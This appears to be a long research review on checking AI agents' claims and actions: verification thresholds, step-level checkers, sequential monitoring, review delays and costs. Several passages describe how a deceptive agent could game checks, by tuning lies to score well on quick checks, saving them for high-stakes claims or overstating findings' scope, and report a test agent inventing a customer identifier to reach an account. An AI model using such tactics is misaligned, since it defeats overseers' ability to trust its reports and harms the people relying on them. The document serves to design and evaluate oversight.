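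One low-compute check lists the facts that the answer requires and measures how closely the most similar sentence found so far matches each one. If any fact lacks a close match, the agent keeps searching. Otherwise, it calls the model. On two sets of questions, this avoided 62% and 68% of the calls to the model and changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

This system uses its lightweight check only to detect when the evidence is not yet sufficient. Roh and Han found the check too weak to establish that the evidence was sufficient, because a sentence can closely resemble a fact without supporting it. They kept the lower of the two thresholds and removed the upper one, so the agent never stops based on a lightweight check alone.

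A user who worries about lies might want the same rule, since a lie does damage only if she accepts it. But the rule saves much checking only when most thorough checks would end in rejection. In the example of 1,000 claims, where 80% are true, she would check 900 claims thoroughly instead of 150.

Disagreement between sources can also trigger a thorough check. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a system that investigates possible attacks on a computer network and calls a language model only when its detection tools disagree. The system called the model in 0.7% of cases when no tool was corrupted, in 54% when one was, and in every case when two or more were. A second version learned how much to trust each tool. With one persistently corrupted tool, it called the model in only 2% of cases because it had learned to ignore the tool that disagreed, which also caused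 its errors. An algorithm that learns when to check can therefore learn to ignore disagreement that should prompt a check.

### If the agent may be lying

The two-threshold model treats the thorough check as correct by definition. This was nearly true in the experiments by Kiyani and colleagues because the thorough check used the answer key, but no answer key exists for an agent's report on new work. In the worked example, 90 false claims went to the thorough check. If that check misses one in five, 18 more false claims get through, and the total rises from 15 to 33.

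The learning algorithm wouldn't detect this, since it counts whatever the thorough check approves as true, and it could make the problem worse. Suppose some lies get a low score from the initial check, but the thorough check wrongly approves them. When the algorithm randomly sends one of these lies to the thorough check, it records that it was about to reject a true claim and lowers the score below which it rejects claims. More lies of that kind then go to the thorough check, which can wrongly approve them.

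The guarantees are also averages over all claims, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent makes 200 false claims and the limit for wrongly accepting them is 5%, the algorithm can accept ten. The error rate would be the same whether these were ten small miscounts or ten false assurances that a backup exists.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that such an average can hide large differences. They prepared 720 answers to questions about finance and science, half of them deliberately wrong, and assumed that a reviewer had time to check 144. One method ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. Another also considered how serious each error was and how easily the reviewer could correct it. The two methods left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed (60.5% and 60.0%), but the first gave the reviewer about 43 errors that she could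 correct from the evidence, while the second gave her about 102.

The second method also failed to send the reviewer any of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, though it sent 93% of the altered numbers. It left 62.5% of the wrong conclusions unreviewed, although Park and colleagues had rated these as the most serious type of error. They chose the ratings and planted the errors themselves, so the percentages don't carry over to real reports. But an agent that knew how such a method worked could exaggerate the scope of its findings with little risk of being caught.

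One remedy is to set different thresholds for different kinds of claims. If accepting a false claim about backups is 1,000 times as bad as having to do a thorough check, the upper threshold for those claims is 0.999. To know whether claims that score 0.999 are true 99.9% of the time, the user would need thorough verdicts on thousands of similar claims. Checking every claim about backups thoroughly is simpler.

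An agent might also adapt to the checks. The calculated thresholds assume a fixed relationship between scores and truth, which no longer holds if the agent learns what scores well on the quick check and makes its lies score 0.98. The learning algorithm is more robust because its guarantee holds even when claims depend on earlier verdicts. However, the guarantee requires that the agent can't predict which claims will be randomly checked, and the agent can still save its lies for the claims where they matter most.

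*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models applicants for benefits who know how likely each kind of claim is to be audited. Those who lie choose the false claim with the highest expected gain, which is the payment minus the penalty times the probability of an audit. If the penalty is $4,000, an audit rate of 25% removes the gain from a lie worth $1,000, but a lie worth $2,000 requires a rate of 50%. The chance of a check therefore depends on what the claimant would gain by lying, even if the claim looks true. A coding agent's claim that it has finished the job might then deserve more checks than its score suggests. It is less clear what would serve as the penalty for an AI agent, which doesn't pay fines.

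## What checking does to tasks with many steps

The thresholds in the previous section apply to one claim at a time, but in a long task each step often depends on earlier ones. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel and refund a ticket. The agent looks up the booking, decides that the customer is entitled to a refund, issues it and reports that the job is done. A checker can wait for the final report or examine each step before it takes effect.

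If the checker rejects the final report, the user discards the work or asks for another attempt. If it rejects a step in the middle, the agent has to find another way forward. The agent may correct the mistake, but it may also repeat the rejected step until it runs out of turns, or get the same result by another route that breaks the rules. If the rejection was a false alarm, the agent may abandon a correct plan. The advantage of rejecting a step early is that the checker can stop an action before it happens, such as an airline paying a refund.

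### Rescued and derailed runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this tradeoff in a formula. Suppose an agent working alone fails a share p of its tasks. If interventions rescue a share r of those failures and derail a share d of the successes, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interventions help only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures they rescue and d is the share of successes they derail. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, and interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and derailed about 56% of the successes. These rates imply a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. If the agent had failed only half of its tasks, interventions with the same r and d would have lowered its success rate by about 22 percentage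 points.

The researchers trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether a run would fail. Given one failing and one successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, this reduced the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to at most 38.5%. Another model, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 points. The largest gain in the main experiments was 2.8 points, on the household tasks.

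Much of the damage seems to come from the interruption itself. A third model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded in 57% of runs without interventions, 51% when the trained predictor triggered them, and 49% when they occurred at random at the same rate. On HotpotQA, the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already right.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested step-by-step checks in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agent talked to a simulated customer, looked up records and changed bookings or orders. They ran each of 165 tasks three times with every combination of two models and three designs, for 2,970 episodes. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which anyone can download and run.

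In the first design, the agent acted without checks. In the second, a planner chose the next step, an actor proposed an action and a checker approved or rejected it using general instructions. The third was the same, except that the checker also had the company's policy rules. After a rejection, the actor saw the reason and could try again. If the checker rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one automatically.

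An episode was a success if the database ended up in the correct state. A success was safe if the agent broke no rules and unsafe otherwise. The rules required the agent to verify the customer's identity, get explicit consent before irreversible changes and use only identifiers it had received.

| Model and domain | Checks | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Tokens, relative to no checks |
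|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | None | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0 |
| | General | 25.3% | 0.7% | 24.7% | 2.7 |
| | Policy | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | None | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 1.0 |
| | General | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 2.6 |
| | Policy | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | None | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% | 1.0 |
| | General | 26.0% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 2.2 |
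| | Policy | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% | 2.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | None | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| | General | 5.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| | Policy | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.0 |

Without checks, safe success was between 0% and 2.6%, and checks didn't reduce it in any setting. It stayed below 5% with checks in all but one setting, but checking didn't cause these low rates. The largest improvement was for GLM-4-9B in the airline tasks, from one safe success in 150 episodes to seven or eight. Overall success changed by at most 3.4 points in either direction.

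The clearer drawback is higher token use (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). The designs with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unchecked design. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, but some of it came from the planner, which the unchecked design lacked. The study didn't test a planner without a checker, so its results can't show how much of the increase came from checking.

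### Why so few successes were safe

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but they also describe this figure as a share of episodes, so its exact meaning is unclear. The figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in retail, where nearly all the successes were still unsafe. Automatic acceptance can't explain these unsafe successes, because it occurred in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with checks.

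A more likely explanation is that the checker's instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, since the agent needs such a search to verify identity. But the most common violation in retail was inventing an identifier, and an agent can do that in a search. In one logged episode without checks, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A checker that followed its instructions would have approved the search. The researchers recommend a program that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results.

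Their figures for recovery also need care. They count an agent as having recovered if it completed the task after at least one rejection, safely or not. They give a range from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in simpler tasks to near zero in retail, but the two ends come from different measures. The zero covers only rejections on safety grounds, and for GPT-OSS-20B in retail there were three of these. The broader measure, which they call policy recovery, gives the following results for the design with policy checks:

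| Model and domain | Success in all episodes | Success after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 5.5% | 6.1% |

Agents rarely succeeded, with or without a rejection. Across both designs with checks, they completed 18.7% of episodes with a rejection and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither. This small difference may exist because harder tasks lead to more rejections. Agents completed only 7.7% of episodes with both a rejection and a tool error.

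More attempts would probably not have helped. In the 28 episodes that reached automatic acceptance, the checker gave the same reason for all three rejections, and only one episode succeeded. Some agents recovered after a single rejection. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund, but the record showed an older booking. The checker blocked the refund, and the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome.

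Both models are small, with about 9 and 20 billion parameters, and more capable agents may recover better. Each model also checked its own proposals, so the agent and checker probably made many of the same mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no independent replication of the figures and gave the finding its lowest rating for certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. The results without checks don't support the survey's summary of the claim, "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate).

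### When blocking a step helps

A better check can make the agent more successful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used a newer version of the same airline test. The researchers wrote four fixed rules that compared each proposed change with the database, instead of asking a model to check it. One rule blocked a cancellation unless the fare, timing and insurance made the booking eligible. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment.

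Blocking helped here because the airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. Cancelling the wrong booking meant failing the task, whereas blocking the request let the agent try something else. In a retail test where the tools already rejected forbidden requests, additional rules did not help.

The rules varied greatly in accuracy. The one for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while one for baggage was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Agents also didn't always recover after being blocked. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules and tested them on the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They also measured only whether the final database was correct, so some of the extra successes could be unsafe by the stricter definition.

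Another approach is to replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. Dantas and colleagues describe a system called Agent-C that does this while the model is writing its request, so the agent never has to recover from a rejection. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the agent's score for task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Checking only the final report

If an agent can safely repeat or undo its work, a checker can wait for the agent's report before checking the work. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, did this with agents that copied and deleted files across a network of storage sites. In one task, the agent had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds. A separate program watched the destination site and released the agent's report only if the file had arrived.

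After a failed check, the program looked for the cause. Some agents had used a site's display name where the service required an internal identifier. The service accepted the request but copied nothing, so the program ran the agent again with the right identifier. If the agent had made a valid request and the network was slow, the program waited. It allowed up to three rounds of checking and then recorded any unresolved task as "unverified".

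Without this control, 33 of 56 copies arrived on time when the network was working normally. With it, agents eventually completed all 56, some after the original deadline. The extra attempts and the corrected identifiers account for at least part of this improvement. Orzechowski and colleagues did not test agents that tried to deceive the program.

A user can also run the agent twice and keep the better result. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that if the user always chose correctly, MiniMax-M2.1 would gain 11 points on HotpotQA, compared with 4 points from intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. But the user has to pay for two complete runs, and neither run may take an irreversible action before she chooses.

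### How false alarms accumulate

Checking every step gives the checker many chances to interrupt good work. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of honest steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that an honest run of 50 steps finishes without interruption is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the checker interrupts about 64% of these runs. It would interrupt about 18% of honest runs with 10 steps and 87% of those with 100.

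If the errors are correlated, the average is still one false alarm per 50-step run, but the alarms cluster in fewer runs. An interrupted run can also still succeed. If one in five interrupted runs fails as a result, a 64% interruption rate causes about 13% of otherwise successful runs to fail.

To interrupt only 5% of honest 50-step runs, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, one twentieth of the original. A stricter alarm threshold could achieve this, but the checker would then miss more false claims.

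Repeated tests cause the same problem when researchers monitor automated evaluations for changes over time. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a conventional test repeated as new data arrived raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the cases where nothing had changed, on two datasets. A sequential test, which accounts for the repeated checks, did so in about 3%.

### Sequential testing with E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to agents. The method uses the scores that any checker gives to an agent's steps to determine when to flag the run. The user sets a limit on the share of successful runs that the method may ever flag, however many steps those runs take.

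After each step t, the method considers all the scores so far, S₁ to Sₜ, and estimates how much more likely they are in a failing run than in a successful one:

Mₜ = p(S₁, …, Sₜ | failure) / p(S₁, …, Sₜ | success)

It learns this ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step, a simple statistical model estimates the chance g that a run with these scores will succeed. If a share π of past runs succeeded, the ratio is

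Mₜ = [(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose 80% of past runs succeeded. Before the first step, g is 0.8 and the ratio is 1. The ratio rises to 4 if the scores then reduce g to 0.5, and to about 23 if they reduce g to 0.15.

If the ratios were exact, the user could flag a run as soon as its ratio reached 1 divided by the limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. Ville's inequality guarantees that at most 5% of successful runs would ever reach 20, even with a check after every step. This is possible because the ratio combines all the evidence so far, so good scores can bring it back down after a poor score raises it.

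Because the ratios are only estimates, E-valuator chooses its threshold from a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest ratio each run reached and sets the threshold so that few of these runs would have crossed it, with a margin for chance. With a 5% limit and the researchers' settings, this takes at least 116 successful runs, and with fewer the method never flags anything. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that this threshold can detect more failures than the exact one, but that the guarantee holds only with high probability because the sample of past runs may be unrepresentative.

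Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of maths problems and questions. These are the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%:

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Raw scores with a threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught nearly as many failing runs as the raw scores did, with about half the false alarms. The comparison with the second method shows that combining the scores makes a large difference and that a better threshold alone isn't enough. Calibrating the score at each step also failed to keep false alarms within the limit. A checker that flags 31% of successful runs is still too disruptive for many uses.

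The user can also save tokens by stopping a run as soon as E-valuator flags it. On the maths dataset MATH, this used 84% of the original tokens, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%. Correct answers per token rose by only about 2%, without counting the compute used for scoring. Stopping early is more valuable if failing runs do damage or waste a reviewer's time.

The method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee a catch rate, which depends on the checker's scores. If an agent's lies score as well as honest work, the ratio stays too low for E-valuator to flag them. The limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the past ones. After an update to the agent, or a move from maths problems to airline bookings, the user would need a new set of runs with known outcomes.

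## How long work waits for a check

A check can stop a harmful action only if its result arrives before the action is taken. The airline's agent can wait for approval before it pays a refund. It can also prepare the refund and the email to the customer while the check runs, then release both once it passes. Or it can pay the refund at once and have someone review the case that evening. The customer waits longest with the first option, but with the last, the airline may be unable to get its money back if the refund was a mistake.

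### What a check can still prevent

Making an action wait for a check can prevent any harm the check detects, including irreparable harm. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before acting on the grounds that an agent can recover from a wrongful refusal, while an action that silently corrupts a file may do permanent damage. But the airline tests showed that agents often fail to recover after a refusal, so delay isn't the only drawback.

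A checker can approve the agent's whole plan in advance or each action as it comes up. Dantas and colleagues point out that approval in advance requires a complete plan, while checking each action can't cover actions that the agent hasn't yet proposed. For example, an action-by-action checker might let an agent cancel a customer's old ticket before anyone learns that the new flight is full.

An agent can also keep working during a check if its work stays in an isolated copy. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that runs later steps in such copies and publishes their results in order, after confirming that each one still fits the real files. The system is meant to make agents faster, but the same arrangement would also suit slow checks of an agent's claims.

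Checking several steps at once wastes work when an early step is wrong. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weak model drafts several steps and a strong one reviews them together. The system keeps the steps before the first bad one and discards the rest, because later steps rest on a mistaken premise even if they look valid. If each step has a 5% chance of being rejected, an agent that drafts ten steps keeps 7.6 on average, compared with 3.6 if the chance is 20%.

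An agent can work provisionally only where the system can contain the effects. *AOSpec* (2026) excludes any effect that its sandbox can't isolate. For example, an agent can draft an email to a customer before the check finishes, but it has to wait for the check before sending it.

A check made after the agent acts can't prevent the first harm, but it can lead someone to undo the action or stop the harm from spreading. If the programmer finds the wrong date in a draft invoice, she corrects it. If the invoice has gone out, she also has to write to the customer. If the agent has deleted the only copy of the records, the check does little more than help her learn what happened.

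A false claim needs to be caught before the first irreversible action that relies on it. For example, a false report that a backup exists does no harm while the original files are still there. The user can wait a week to check the report, as long as she does so before deleting the originals.

Whether to hold an agent's actions until they are checked depends on how much money is saved by stopping a harmful action instead of catching it afterwards. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful and the check recognises 80% of those. Holding 1,000 actions then prevents 16 harms that a later check would have caught too late to prevent. If each delay costs $1, holding all 1,000 is worthwhile only if preventing each of those harms saves more than $62.50 on average. Preventing a bad edit to a file with a saved history probably doesn't save that much, but preventing a bad payment may.

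Few actions may need to wait for a check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, about a third of runs with 50 calls would include at least one irreversible call, if such calls occurred independently. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and its model Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session.

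As users of Anthropic's coding agent gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action beforehand to supervising the agent while it works. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. But the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, and the agent may have already sent an email, for example, before the user notices a problem and interrupts.

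### Delays from automated checks

Several 2026 systems have published timings for their automated checks. Most of these checks look for unsafe or forbidden actions, not false claims, but the delay depends mainly on whether a model has to make a judgement.

Checking against fixed rules is almost instant. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a formal rule check took 0.44 milliseconds on average, while a model judge took 15.3 seconds and occasionally almost three minutes. Tool receipts take about 12 milliseconds per response, also too fast for a user to notice.

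Other model judges are faster. The one in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes 1.2 seconds per call. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a model trained for the job, which takes 0.6 seconds per call and accounts for 7% of the total time on a task. In *VIGIL* (2026), a model translates an agent's instructions into formal rules, and a program then applies them to every action. This adds 4.4 seconds to a run of any length, about as long as a coding agent's ordinary command takes.

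A rejection adds more time, because the agent has to think again. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the average step took 1.9 seconds without checks and 7.0 seconds with them, including the agent's revisions. In the worst case, a step took an extra 24 seconds.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured the effect on whole tasks in the simulated airline. Its checker is a model that reads the conversation and the company's policy before any action that changes a booking or issues a certificate. Lookups go ahead without a check.

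| Agent | Checker | Median time per approved check | Mean task time without checks | Mean task time with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Same model | 7.9 s | 32.4 s | 45.3 s |
| GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4-mini | 2.6 s | 32.4 s | 32.8 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same model | 11.3 s | 38.7 s | 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same model | 19.2 s | 67.5 s | 112.3 s |

When the agent and checker were the same model, tasks took 40–66% longer, partly because rejections led to more conversation, but the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. Some checks achieved nothing. In one case, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the airline's system then refused the payment because the balance was too low.

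A system can reduce the average delay by sending only doubtful actions to a model. *Agent-Sentry* sends 3.1% of actions to the model, which lowers the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.07. An action sent to the model still waits the full 1.2 seconds.

The delay is much longer if the system asks a person. Chen, Hu and Wang (*SAFETY SENTRY*, 2026) trained a small model to choose between executing an action, refusing it and asking the user. The operator can adjust how readily it asks. Asking less often reduces the wait, but a checker can ask too rarely. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models they compared, asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have executed without asking, but it executed more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

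### Delays from human review

People usually take hours or days to decide on an agent's pull request. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in 2,807 popular public projects. People merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, while 6.9% were still open when the data ended. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for OpenAI's Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. A model judge that takes 1.2 seconds per check could make about 27,000 checks in nine hours.

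The averages were much higher than the medians, at 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 hours for the other two, because some pull requests waited a very long time. Even these averages leave out pull requests that were still open. They also measure elapsed time, including nights, weekends and revisions, so a decision that took 13 hours may have involved only ten minutes of reading.

Codex users may submit simpler changes, or merge work they have already looked at, so the differences between agents don't show that reviewers work faster on code from Codex. The study also doesn't compare the agents' pull requests with ones written by people.

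An automated first review doesn't seem to speed up merging much. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after a review by Copilot, people's pull requests were about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment, while bots' pull requests were 21.5% less likely. These are correlations, and the lower rate for bots could reflect poorer work.

Slow automated tests can delay human review. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), reviews were faster in projects that ran automated tests, but slower when those tests took a long time.

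### How queues form

Much of the delay in human review can come from waiting for the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day, and they arrive at random at an average rate of a per day. The mean time from arrival to the end of the review is

1 / (10 − a) days

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to a finished review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
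| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

The reviewer has time for every pull request in each row, but a queue still forms because 12 arrive on some days and six on others. She can't use a quiet morning to review work that hasn't arrived. The busier she is, the fewer quiet periods she has to catch up.

The last column shows the average number of pull requests waiting for approval or, if work goes live before the check, the average number of unreviewed changes in use. At 9.5 arrivals a day, that number is 19.

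Now suppose the team adopts an agent and arrivals rise to 16 a day. The backlog grows by about six a day, and the average wait keeps growing with it. The team can keep the queue stable by reviewing less than 62.5% of the pull requests (ten out of 16). But at 60% the mean time is still 2.5 days, and to get back to half a day the reviewer can cover only 50%. Alternatively, the team can add a second, equally fast reviewer. If both take work from one shared queue, they can review everything in an average of 0.28 days.

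This is the simplest standard queue model. It assumes that pull requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that none leave the queue before review. It also assumes that one reviewer works without breaks, at the same average speed however long the queue is, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Real waits will be longer if an agent submits its work in bursts, and shorter if the reviewer works faster when the queue grows.

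Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general model in which review times can vary by any amount. The mean wait before a review starts is

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × s

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, s is the mean time per review, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The simple model has c² = 1. With eight arrivals a day, its mean wait is 0.4 days, and the review itself takes another 0.1. If c² is 4, the wait rises to a full day, even though the average review takes no longer.

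Agents can increase this variation because some of their errors get past the reviewer and need long repairs later. Suppose a team receives four jobs every five hours, and each takes an hour on average without an agent, with c² = 1. The mean wait is four hours. With an agent, someone reviews each job for half an hour, but 5% of the jobs later need another eight hours of repair. The average work per job falls to 54 minutes, but the mean wait rises to about 5.5 hours because other jobs queue behind the repairs.

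Bartolucci and Vivo also derive how a reviewer should respond to a long queue if her aim is to minimise total costs. Since each minute of review delays everything else in the queue, she should check only the riskier work and spend less time on each check. This shortens the queue but lets more errors through when the agent is producing the most work. The result comes from a model, not from observations of reviewers.

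### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

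By the end, active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI tools account for only part of this increase. The researchers estimated the tools' effect by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting them, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use in April 2026. Two methods with stricter comparison groups gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

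The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the way the company reviewed code changed:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

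The share of pull requests that received a comment fell about as much as it would have if reviewers' capacity were fixed. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, the share would have fallen from 39% to about 19%. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read those carefully too, but the records don't show whether she did.

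The drop in human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. However, these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and problems such as duplicated code can take more than a week to cause trouble.

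The study shows that human review can fail to keep up with AI-written code even at a company that was keen on AI and put no limit on its use. Because of these conditions, He and colleagues regard the gains in output as an upper bound, not a typical result. A single case can't show how common this pattern is or whether unreviewed merges are rising elsewhere. It also can't separate the effects of AI from those of the company's review policies, which applied to everyone.

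AI-written pull requests also waited about 15% longer for a first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The time from that review to the decision was about 20% longer. They got about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have looked at them more closely, or developers may have used AI for harder work.

In 2025, delays grew across the company until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than 66 hours from the first commit (saved change) to the merge. That figure then fell, but mainly because more pull requests skipped detailed human review, so the drop doesn't show that reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

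## What checks cost, and when spot checks are enough

The software company that doubled its output handled the extra work partly by merging more pull requests without human review. Whether that is a good way to save money depends on how much the reviews cost and how many false claims they would have caught.

### Cost per false claim caught

Suppose an automated check costs a per claim, and a person who investigates a flag costs h. Each false alarm costs a further v in delayed or abandoned work. If a share p of claims is false, and the check has catch rate r and false-alarm rate f, the average cost of catching one false claim is

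a / (rp) + h + (h + v) × f(1 − p) / (rp)

The first term is the cost of computation, which the user pays for every claim. The second is the time the person spends on the false claim itself. The third is the number of false alarms per false claim caught, multiplied by the cost of each alarm.

The table uses the checker from the thousand-claim example, which has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The prices are invented: 10 cents per check, $10 for ten minutes of a person's time and $5 for each delay.

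| Share of claims that are false | Computation | Time on the false claim | False alarms | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.63 | $10 | $3.00 | $13.63 |
| 5% | $2.50 | $10 | $14.25 | $26.75 |
| 1% | $12.50 | $10 | $74.25 | $96.75 |
| 0.1% | $125.00 | $10 | $749.25 | $884.25 |

As the agent gets more accurate, catching each false claim costs more, mostly because of false alarms. Paying $884 per catch is worthwhile only if the average false claim would do more than $884 of harm. The automated check is cheaper than having a person examine every claim. At $10 per claim, a reviewer who never made a mistake would cost $200 per catch if 5% of claims were false, and $10,000 if 0.1% were.

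Catching the last few false claims costs much more than these averages. When the user in the first section set her checker to flag anything doubtful, it caught eight more false claims but raised 19 more false alarms for each one. At these prices, each of those eight catches costs $295, compared with $26.75 for each of the first 40.

The share of claims checked doesn't appear in the formula. If the user checks a random tenth of the claims, she spends a tenth as much and catches a tenth as many false ones. Spot checks therefore reduce total spending, but not the amount spent per false claim caught.

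### Measured costs

Careful checks can use much more computation than simple ones. Sun and colleagues report that VeriCUA, the system that looks for evidence on the device itself, makes tens of calls to tools and models per task, about ten times as many as a judge that answers in one call. On phone tasks, a VeriCUA check took 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a simpler system that wrote one checking program per task and ran it once.

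VeriCUA spent about half of its time writing the checks and a third evaluating the results. Inspecting the device and reading the evidence together took less than ten seconds. The system can reuse its checks when an agent repeats a task, so routine work should be faster to verify than the tasks in the test.

The accuracy figures for the phone tasks imply that somewhat more than half of them had failed, so VeriCUA used roughly 77,000 tokens for each failed task it rejected. If only 5% of the tasks had failed and its accuracy had been the same, it would have used about 850,000 tokens for each.

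VeriCUA also rejected or left undecided 12% of the successful phone tasks, 29% of the successful desktop tasks and 40% of those in scientific software. The judge that saw only a screenshot rejected 30%, 25% and 40%. VeriCUA, the more expensive check, let through far fewer failures in all three tests but accepted more of the successful tasks than the screenshot judge only on the phone. Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to selecting training data and assigning rewards than to interactive use.

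For many claims, computation is still cheap compared with human review. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, 39,200 tokens cost about 12 cents, the same as seven seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. The customer-service agents would be inexpensive by this standard, even though step-by-step checks at least doubled their token use.

The hours people spend checking AI output are harder to estimate, because the studies of pull requests measured waiting time, not reading time. An article in Observer cites a survey of 154 US market-research professionals, 90% of whom said they spent about seven hours a week fixing AI output before senior leaders saw it. However, the survey was for the AI Trust Index, a product from the vendor Knit, the respondents estimated their own hours, and fixing output isn't the same as checking it.

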